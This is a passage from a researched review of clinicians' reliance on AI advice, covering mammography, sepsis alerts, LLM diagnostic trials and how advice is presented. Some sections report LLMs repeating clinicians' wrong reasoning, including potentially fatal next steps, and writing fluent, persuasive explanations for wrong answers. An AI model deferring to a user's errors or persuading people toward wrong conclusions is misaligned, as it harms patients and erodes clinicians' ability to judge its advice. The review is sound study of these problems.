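The AI may have caused that shift, because a low score can reassure a reader even when it comes with a mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram on which the tool placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly identified a suspicious area without the AI, but only two did with it.

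The eye-tracking data give some support to the idea that readers searched less thoroughly when the AI found nothing. On cancers the AI missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which is evidence against a general change between the two sessions. But the differences are small, and accounts of the study conflict on one of them. Taib and colleagues link slightly shorter fixations to the AI's false marks, while AuntMinnie links them to the missed cancers.

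The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set (35%), far more than a good tool would miss. If a tool in clinical use missed 10% (an assumed figure), a 32-point drop in sensitivity on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by about three points. Better detection of the other 90% could more than offset that loss. AI support raised cancer detection in the large Swedish screening trial, and RSNA (2025) describes another eye-tracking study in which AI improved radiologists' accuracy.

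Manufacturers could reduce missed cancers by making the software mark more areas, but readings would take longer. The median reading took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas.

### Treatment decisions when patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors often see how their patients fare, which ought to expose bad advice over time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether it does in two online experiments with 223 physicians, 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

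The AI's classification was wrong because both groups responded identically to the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the drug worked. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and measure | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating for both groups |
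|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients and only three of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. Given the drug's true effect, this would mean six or seven fewer recoveries in the first group and one or two fewer in the second. The physicians' average rating for the "low sensitivity" group was almost exactly right, but they wrongly believed that the drug worked better in the other group.

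Physicians who followed the label also saw less of the evidence that could have shown it was wrong. A physician who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees only three go without the drug, too few to judge whether it helps. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of these patients and saw about 16 recover. This looked like success, but the same share would have recovered without treatment.

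Believing the label at first was reasonable, because the physicians had no other information about the patients and nobody had told them whether the AI system had been validated. In practice, doctors can compare a label with histories, examinations and test results. The researchers also recruited participants through an online survey platform and relied on their word that they were doctors. The finding that applies best to clinical practice is that experience with a tool may not correct mistaken trust in it if the tool determines who gets treated.

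Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection also applies here, because no group received the same labels from a human. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification they did not explicitly present as AI-based. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their attitudes to AI nor their ratings of the system's reliability significantly predicted how often they gave the drug.

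### Experience, time pressure and confidence

Less experienced clinicians tend to follow wrong advice more often, as they did in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast among 20 radiology residents. The residents read reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with a right or wrong AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

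Each group had only ten residents, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. The reports already described what the images showed, so a resident who could interpret the description would have seen that the estimate contradicted it. The NHS readers had far more experience and still missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked. Experience may protect clinicians better when the advice conflicts with evidence in front of them than when it discourages them from looking, but two small studies of different tasks can only suggest this.

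A hospital can't use years in practice alone to identify the staff most likely to follow wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues found that none of the characteristics they measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted which physicians would accept wrong advice. Some who always accepted it were relatively accurate overall.

Time pressure may make errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts worked unaided and then, two weeks later, with a real AI model that made substantial errors on about half the images. In each round, they had ten seconds to answer for half the images.

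The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), a wrong AI prediction led an expert to move from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one. Correct predictions led experts to make the opposite change in only 29 estimates.

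This can happen even when experts only partly accept the advice. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|),

where 0 means that the expert ignored the AI and 1 means that the expert adopted its figure. Suppose the true share is 20%, the expert first says 20% and the AI says 40%. If the expert compromises on 30%, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5, and the answer is now on the wrong side of the threshold. The average in the study was 0.51.

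Under time pressure, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The number of right answers lost to wrong advice was 19 out of 280 both with and without the time limit, but the average error in those cases grew from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under the limit. With so few cases, the researchers could describe this difference but not test it reliably, and they could easily have missed a change in frequency. A ten-second countdown also differs from the pressure of a long list of waiting cases.

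The experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more. The experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the AI. Agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, so a clinician's high confidence in an AI-assisted answer is weak evidence that they checked it.

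### A model that misjudges one group of patients

Some AI errors mainly affect one kind of patient. In a 2023 study published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, the study randomised 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see no explanations.

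AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the following results.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The explanations were images showing which features the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images made clear that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have disregarded the predictions for that reason, but the 2.2-point improvement with explanations was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients.

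A hospital that looks only at average accuracy could miss this kind of harm. Suppose a tool performs like the standard model for 90% of patients and like the biased one for the other 10%. Compared with working without AI, clinicians' overall accuracy would be slightly better, at about 74.5%, but their accuracy for the 10% would be 11 points worse. A model biased by age could misjudge Mrs Pryce, who is 82, while the hospital's overall results improved. Testers should therefore report clinicians' accuracy separately for each group of patients that the tool might misjudge.

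Later work found that explanations can themselves be harmful. Solan (2026), in *Study*, describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI-generated explanations significantly lowered junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The explanations in Jabbour's study came from the model and exposed its faulty reasoning, whereas LLMs can produce a plausible argument for a wrong answer, which gives an inexperienced reader more reason to believe it.

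### Wrong advice in real consultations

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases or stored images, and doctors may behave differently with a patient in the room. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians had copied from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not. The two groups also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

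This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it tells us little about how the physicians would respond to errors. If PreA's content was mostly right, a physician who accepted all of it might have written much the same note without it. To detect over-reliance in real consultations, researchers must first establish which advice was wrong. They could do this in the older study of mistaken ECG readings described in *Black Box Warning*.

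## When clinicians reject or ignore good advice

A doctor who distrusts every AI suggestion avoids following wrong ones but gains nothing from a tool that is usually right. A 2024 trial drew attention to this problem when doctors with GPT-4 hardly outscored doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes adapted from real cases. Half could use ChatGPT Plus (GPT-4) alongside their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

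The physicians took part in late 2023, and much better models have since replaced GPT-4, so the trial no longer shows what current AI can do. GPT-4 scored 92%, but part of its lead may reflect more thorough written answers. Graders gave points for the final diagnosis, and also for each plausible diagnosis, the findings for and against it, and the next steps. A model can write out every relevant finding in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave some out.

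Three explanations for the doctors' small gain have circulated since:

- Poor prompting. The researchers had refined their own prompt for GPT-4, but they gave the doctors no training, and five of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had never used an LLM.
- Anchoring. A doctor who has settled on a first diagnosis may read the model's answer mainly for support.
- Dismissal of contrary suggestions. Rodman, one of the trial's investigators, said that physicians "didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with", as Quartz reports.

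Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of them. To do so, the researchers would have had to record each doctor's diagnosis before the doctor saw GPT-4's, and give some doctors GPT-4's answer to a well-written prompt instead of a chat window.

### What later trials found

Later trials mostly found that AI helped doctors, but not enough for them to match the AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians made treatment decisions about five vignettes. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They did not outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

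In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 doctors, mostly French kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. They also cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues of two workflows meant to help doctors and AI work together. The table compares these two trials with the 2024 one. The AI outscored unassisted doctors, and the last column shows what share of that gap doctors closed when they had AI assistance. The trials used different cases and scoring, so the other columns can only be compared within a row.

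| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, two workflows | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | about 47% and 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | about 51% |

Poor prompting can't be the whole explanation for under-reliance, because doctors also under-relied on GPT-5 in the kidney trial, where their prompting could not have affected its advice. They answered first and then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these (48%) and left 93 wrong. The trial doesn't show whether they were anchored on their first answer or couldn't tell that GPT-5's was better.

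Chanda and colleagues found a somewhat higher rate of correction among 46 dermatology physicians. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites sources for its answer. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). The rate was 77% when the physician judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and 34% when none seemed to. Physicians were also more likely to abandon a right answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

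The citations may not have caused all of this difference. The physicians themselves rated the citations, and those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

Before the 2024 trial, some of the same researchers tested more directly whether physicians change their decisions after seeing advice. In that study, published as *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice or questioning it themselves. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male actor, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor. Before the advice, only 12% chose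 the correct first step, which was full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department.

So doctors don't refuse AI advice on principle. But the study used a single case and had no control group that reconsidered its answers without advice. GPT-4 also received a written summary that stated the ECG abnormality, while the physicians had to spot it themselves. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a less urgent stress test instead, and physicians equally open to its advice might then have made worse decisions.

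Specialists may benefit less from AI advice than less experienced physicians, but the evidence conflicts. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved diagnosis among less experienced physicians but not among specialists. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 42% to 69% among mid-career orthopaedic physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. These physicians all saw the same 40 cases twice, so some of their improvement may have come from seeing the cases again.

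### Counting distrust of right answers alongside trust in wrong ones

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied which AI answers physicians prefer. An agentic system can use tools such as literature search, image analysis and clinical calculators while it works on a case, and the one in this study showed its user each step. Three physicians divided 315 cases with images among themselves and ranked three answers to each, from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The researchers counted a first-place ranking as trust, and second or third place as distrust.

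Distrust is calculated as a percentage of a system's right answers, and misplaced trust as a percentage of its wrong answers. With tools, o3 was right in about 110 cases and wrong in about 205. Without tools, it was right in about 70 and wrong in about 245.

| System | Right answers ranked second or third | Wrong answers ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 5 of about 110 (4.6%) | 49 of about 205 (23.9%) |
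| o3 without tools | 37 of about 70 (52.9%) | 67 of about 245 (27.4%) |

The two percentages in each row can't be added together. Over all 315 cases, the two kinds of mistake came to 17% with tools and 33% without. Physicians made 50 fewer mistakes with tools, 32 fewer when the system's answer was right and 18 fewer when it was wrong. The drop on wrong answers came partly from the system giving fewer of them, since the share of wrong answers that physicians ranked first fell only slightly.

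The rankings are a poor measure of trust, however. If o3 gave the right answer both with and without tools, one of those answers still had to rank below the other and count as distrusted. The top-ranked answer also counted as trusted even if all three were wrong. The physicians made no decisions of their own that the AI could have changed, so the 52.9% is not an under-reliance rate and isn't comparable with the figures from the trials above.

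Physicians rejected the tool-using system's reasoning in 50 cases, most often because it was circular (21 cases) or misapplied the evidence the system had found (15). When they preferred its reasoning, it was most often because it cited literature or guidelines. That is a good reason only if the source supports the answer, as the CORA results show.

### How false alarms teach clinicians to ignore alerts

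Clinicians may also ignore correct advice because the same tool has so often been wrong. The sepsis alert for Mrs Pryce could come from a program like the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The table is based on their counts.

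| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%. The number of flagged patients for each true case is therefore

6,971 ÷ 843 ≈ 8.3,

which means about seven false alarms for every true one. This counts each flagged stay once, so staff who receive repeated alerts about the same patient see more.

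Many of the true alerts also came too late to be useful or were for patients doctors were already treating. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients (6,971 ÷ 183) to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up. Assuming ten minutes per assessment, that would take more than six hours away from other patients.

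Ignoring such alerts is partly rational. An alert raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from about 7% to 12%, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 88% of the time. But a 12% chance of a life-threatening illness still justifies a quick look, and dismissing every alert would mean missing the 843 true ones. Staff who get used to ignoring alerts might also ignore those from a better model that replaces this one.

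The study counted alerts and diagnoses but did not measure how staff responded, so it can't show how many true alerts they ignored. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports some direct evidence of alert fatigue at the same hospital. The university paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many.

Epic had reported better performance for its sepsis model than the Michigan team found. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns partly to predict what clinicians have already noticed.

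A newer version performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

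False alarms remain common because sepsis is rare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers three hospitals where about 33 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The new version flagged 62% of those stays, or about 20. It also flagged 12.4% of the other 967, or about 120, so there were six false alarms for every true one. When the researchers assessed predictions hour by hour, as staff would see them, the ratio was 24 to one.

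Tuttle and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, lowered the model's hourly performance from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They suggest that an early false alarm mutes a later, correct one. They tested a version not adjusted to the hospitals' own patients, and an adjusted one would probably do better.

### Detection tasks in which AI helped

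AI has helped clinicians most clearly when it points to something they can see. MASAI, a large Swedish mammography trial, randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, who draws on the trial's successive reports, detection rose from 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading to 6.4 with AI support, or about one extra cancer for every 700 women screened.

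Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra cancers found did not bring more false alarms. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or whether some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

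Software that marks possible polyps on the live video has also helped doctors in trials of colonoscopy. The usual measure of success is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In a trial of 685 patients, this share was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it. In a trial of 1,058 patients, it was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Most of the gain in the first trial came from adenomas smaller than 10 mm, and neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer developed cancer.

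Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check the AI's advice explains the contrast with GPT-4. An endoscopist can check a marked spot by looking at it for a few seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor can't easily tell when the AI's diagnosis is better. None of the trials tested this hypothesis.

Some evidence fits the hypothesis poorly. Sánchez based the contrast on the 2024 trial alone, but the kidney trial and Everett and colleagues' trial found clear gains in open-ended diagnosis. Clinicians can also fail to act on correct advice that is easy to check. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians saw AI output for chest X-rays, and it was always right about whether a lung had collapsed. The alert led them to order a CT scan for only about two-thirds of the subtle collapses they had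 first missed. When the software marks nothing, as with the cancers that the NHS readers missed, clinicians have no spot to check.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving doctors the same diagnosis with or without a finding they can quickly verify. For Mrs Pryce, an LLM might only put a blood clot first on its list, or it might also suggest that the team compare her calves. If the effort of checking explains under-reliance, doctors should accept the second version more often when it is right. The experiment would also need wrong diagnoses with equally checkable findings, because the CORA citations were quick to read and still misled physicians.

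### Whether a clinician should review every AI decision

If an AI system does better alone than with a doctor, the doctor's review makes decisions worse on average. Some people conclude that the system should make certain decisions alone, while others want clinicians to review every decision and get better at it. By the published counts from the CORA study, CORA's own answers were right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), and the physicians' final answers were right in 608 (82.6%).

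| Effect of the physician's review | Cases |
|---|---|
| CORA was wrong and the physician's final answer was right | 31 |
| CORA was right and the physician's final answer was wrong | 67 |
| Net change in right answers | −36 |

Accepting every answer would have given 36 more right answers but let through the 31 errors that physicians stopped. Review would still be worthwhile if those 31 errors were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the 67 that physicians introduced (67 ÷ 31). Nobody measured harm, and the cases were exam-style questions.

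Part of the case for leaving some decisions to the system is how often this pattern recurs. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Software has also already screened patients without a specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it examined photographs of the retina for eye disease, and it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without disease, according to Sánchez.

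Requiring a specialist to see every case also makes patients wait longer, which strengthens the argument. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) describes John Pandolfino, an acid reflux specialist whose patients waited weeks for appointments that many of them did not need. He built a tool called GERDBot to reduce that caseload.

People who want clinicians to review everything can reply that the AI's scores depend on work clinicians have already done. Goh and colleagues warn against treating their trial as support for diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information in each vignette. Bentegeac and colleagues make the same point about their kidney cases, and recommend using the AI's output as a list of possibilities for a clinician to verify. Clinicians are also still responsible for the result, and Sánchez notes that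 they may face legal claims if they follow wrong advice or reject right advice.

The disagreement is largely about whether the AI still outperforms clinicians when nobody has prepared the case for it. Retinal screening comes closest to needing no such preparation, because the software works from a standard photograph and answers one narrow question. Mrs Pryce's diagnosis needs much more, because someone has to examine her leg first. The evidence therefore supports unsupervised decisions by AI much more strongly in a few narrow tasks than at the bedside, even where the AI outperforms clinicians on written cases.

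## Choosing when and how the advice appears

When a clinician makes the final decision, the way the advice is presented can change how often they follow it. A hospital or its supplier chooses when the advice appears, what form it takes, whether it comes with an explanation or a confidence rating, and how much effort it takes to accept. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found little research on most of these choices. Nineteen studies tested explanations, but only two tested displays of the AI's certainty, and one tested whether the advice came before or after the clinician's own judgement. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings.

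### Before or after the clinician's own judgement

Seeing AI advice first gives the clinician a better starting point when the advice is right and a worse one when it is wrong. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared showing the advice before and after physicians gave their own answers. The trial included 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working through a case alongside a physician. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional references, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then revised or kept their answers.

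The system also produced a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's, marked agreements and disagreements, and included a short critique of each diagnosis. The AI-second group saw the table straight away, and the AI-first group could ask for it.

On the vignettes from the 2024 GPT-4 trial, physicians averaged 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% without AI. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. For the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). When the researchers excluded six AI-second physicians who had not followed the instructions, the AI-first group was also faster, at 631 seconds per case against 723. With those six included, the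 difference in time was not significant.

The trial has several limits:

- The 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so that group's gain includes any benefit from simply looking at the case again.
- No group used ordinary GPT-4, so the trial can't show whether the contrast table made the difference. The physicians also had more experience with LLMs than those in the 2024 trial.
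- The researchers planted no errors, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so the trial mostly measured how physicians respond to good advice.

Jackson and colleagues' single study of order also favoured showing the advice first. The best evidence for asking people to record their own judgement first comes from outside medicine. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, 160 trainee teachers answered 12 questions with AI recommendations, half of them misleading. Those who recorded their own judgement first were less susceptible to the misleading recommendations, but they also went through an extra review stage, so the order alone may not explain the result.

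These findings are compatible if advice has more influence when clinicians see it early. Suppose that showing the advice first rather than second raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when the advice is right and lowers it by 20 when the advice is wrong. Showing it first would then improve average accuracy only if the advice is right more than 80% of the time (20 ÷ (20 + 5)). A hospital can measure both effects in a seeded-error test by showing the advice first to some clinicians and second to others.

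### Keeping the model's answer independent

If the clinician answers first and the model is given that answer, the model may repeat it. Everett and colleagues checked for this in 58 cases. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given them (AI-second), compared with 3% when it had not (AI-first), even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently. A physician may take such agreement for confirmation.

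In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. When they added a clinician's reasoning that left out the true diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. The models also repeated dangerous next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting. Newer models may do even better, but a hospital should test the one it buys.

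A system can avoid the problem by producing and storing its answer before it receives the clinician's. The clinician can still commit to an answer before seeing the system's, because the software can delay showing it. If the model must see the clinician's reasoning, telling it that the clinician is uncertain may help. Lopez and colleagues found that this recovered accuracy lost to wrong reasoning in the three models they tested.

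### A recommendation, a critique or a flag

Designers often assume that offering several options protects a clinician's judgement better than naming one. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with 228 critical care physicians and six complex sepsis cases. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

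| What the physicians saw | Chose a treatment the panel rated best |
|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, but showing a single recommendation did significantly better than showing options to avoid. The recommendations were often poor, so physicians adjusted them. A physician might accept the suggested amount of fluid, for example, but change the vasopressor. Showing several options seemed to take attention away from the patient, and one physician complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

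A single recommendation still caused some over-reliance. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor. The result may also apply better to doses than to diagnoses, because a doctor can give half a litre less fluid than the AI recommends but can't choose a diagnosis halfway between pneumonia and a blood clot.

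Another approach is for the AI to comment after the clinician has made a plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, an LLM tool used by Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In the first version, clinicians had to request feedback on a visit. Penda wanted more clinicians to use the tool without creating alert fatigue, so a later version comments at key decision points and colour-codes its responses. Green requires no action, yellow is advisory and red requires the clinician to review the comment before continuing.

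A randomised trial of AI Consult involved 103 clinicians at 16 clinics. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that the tool was safe and improved the quality of decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD. Failures were so rare that the tool had little room to reduce them. The control group had no AI feature, so the trial can't show whether a critique works better than a recommendation.

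A flag gives the clinician the least information, and its wording matters. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which clinicians agreed with AI more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than as a neutral description. Neutral wording therefore suits a tool that is often wrong. If only 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, as with the original Epic model in Michigan, the alert should show that figure and prompt staff to assess the patient, not to start antibiotics.

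### Explanations and persuasion

An explanation should help clinicians tell right advice from wrong (discrimination). Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's answer in a different format. The table gives ranges because GPT-4's explanation was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, regardless of whether its diagnosis was correct.

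| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

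Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors, but their figures support this only when it is compared with the five-diagnosis list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Part of the 12.2-point gain also came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its answers more accurate.

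The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, but this excluded the cases in which the format could matter most. A statistical adjustment covering all the cases did favour step-by-step reasoning, so the format itself may still help.

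The poor result for the five-diagnosis list is concerning because the design is common. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. That explanation fits the high rate at which physicians followed wrong advice, but they did not test it directly.

A persuasive explanation can make clinicians trust advice more without helping them tell right advice from wrong, because an LLM can write equally fluent reasons for both. Suppose clinicians follow 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and an explanation raises these figures to 90% and 50%. The gap is still 40 points. If the tool is right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 cases they follow 90 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. Average accuracy may well rise, but each of the tool's errors is more likely to reach the patient.

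An explanation can help clinicians tell right advice from wrong only if it contains something that looks different when the advice is wrong, such as a blood result they can check against the record. In practice, explanations do not reliably improve performance. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured it, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

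Clinicians' impressions don't reliably show whether an explanation works. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated all the formats about equally helpful. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of difficult eye cases in which conversational AI made clinicians more confident even when their answer had changed from right to wrong. The rise in confidence was unjustified in about a third of cases.

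### Confidence signals

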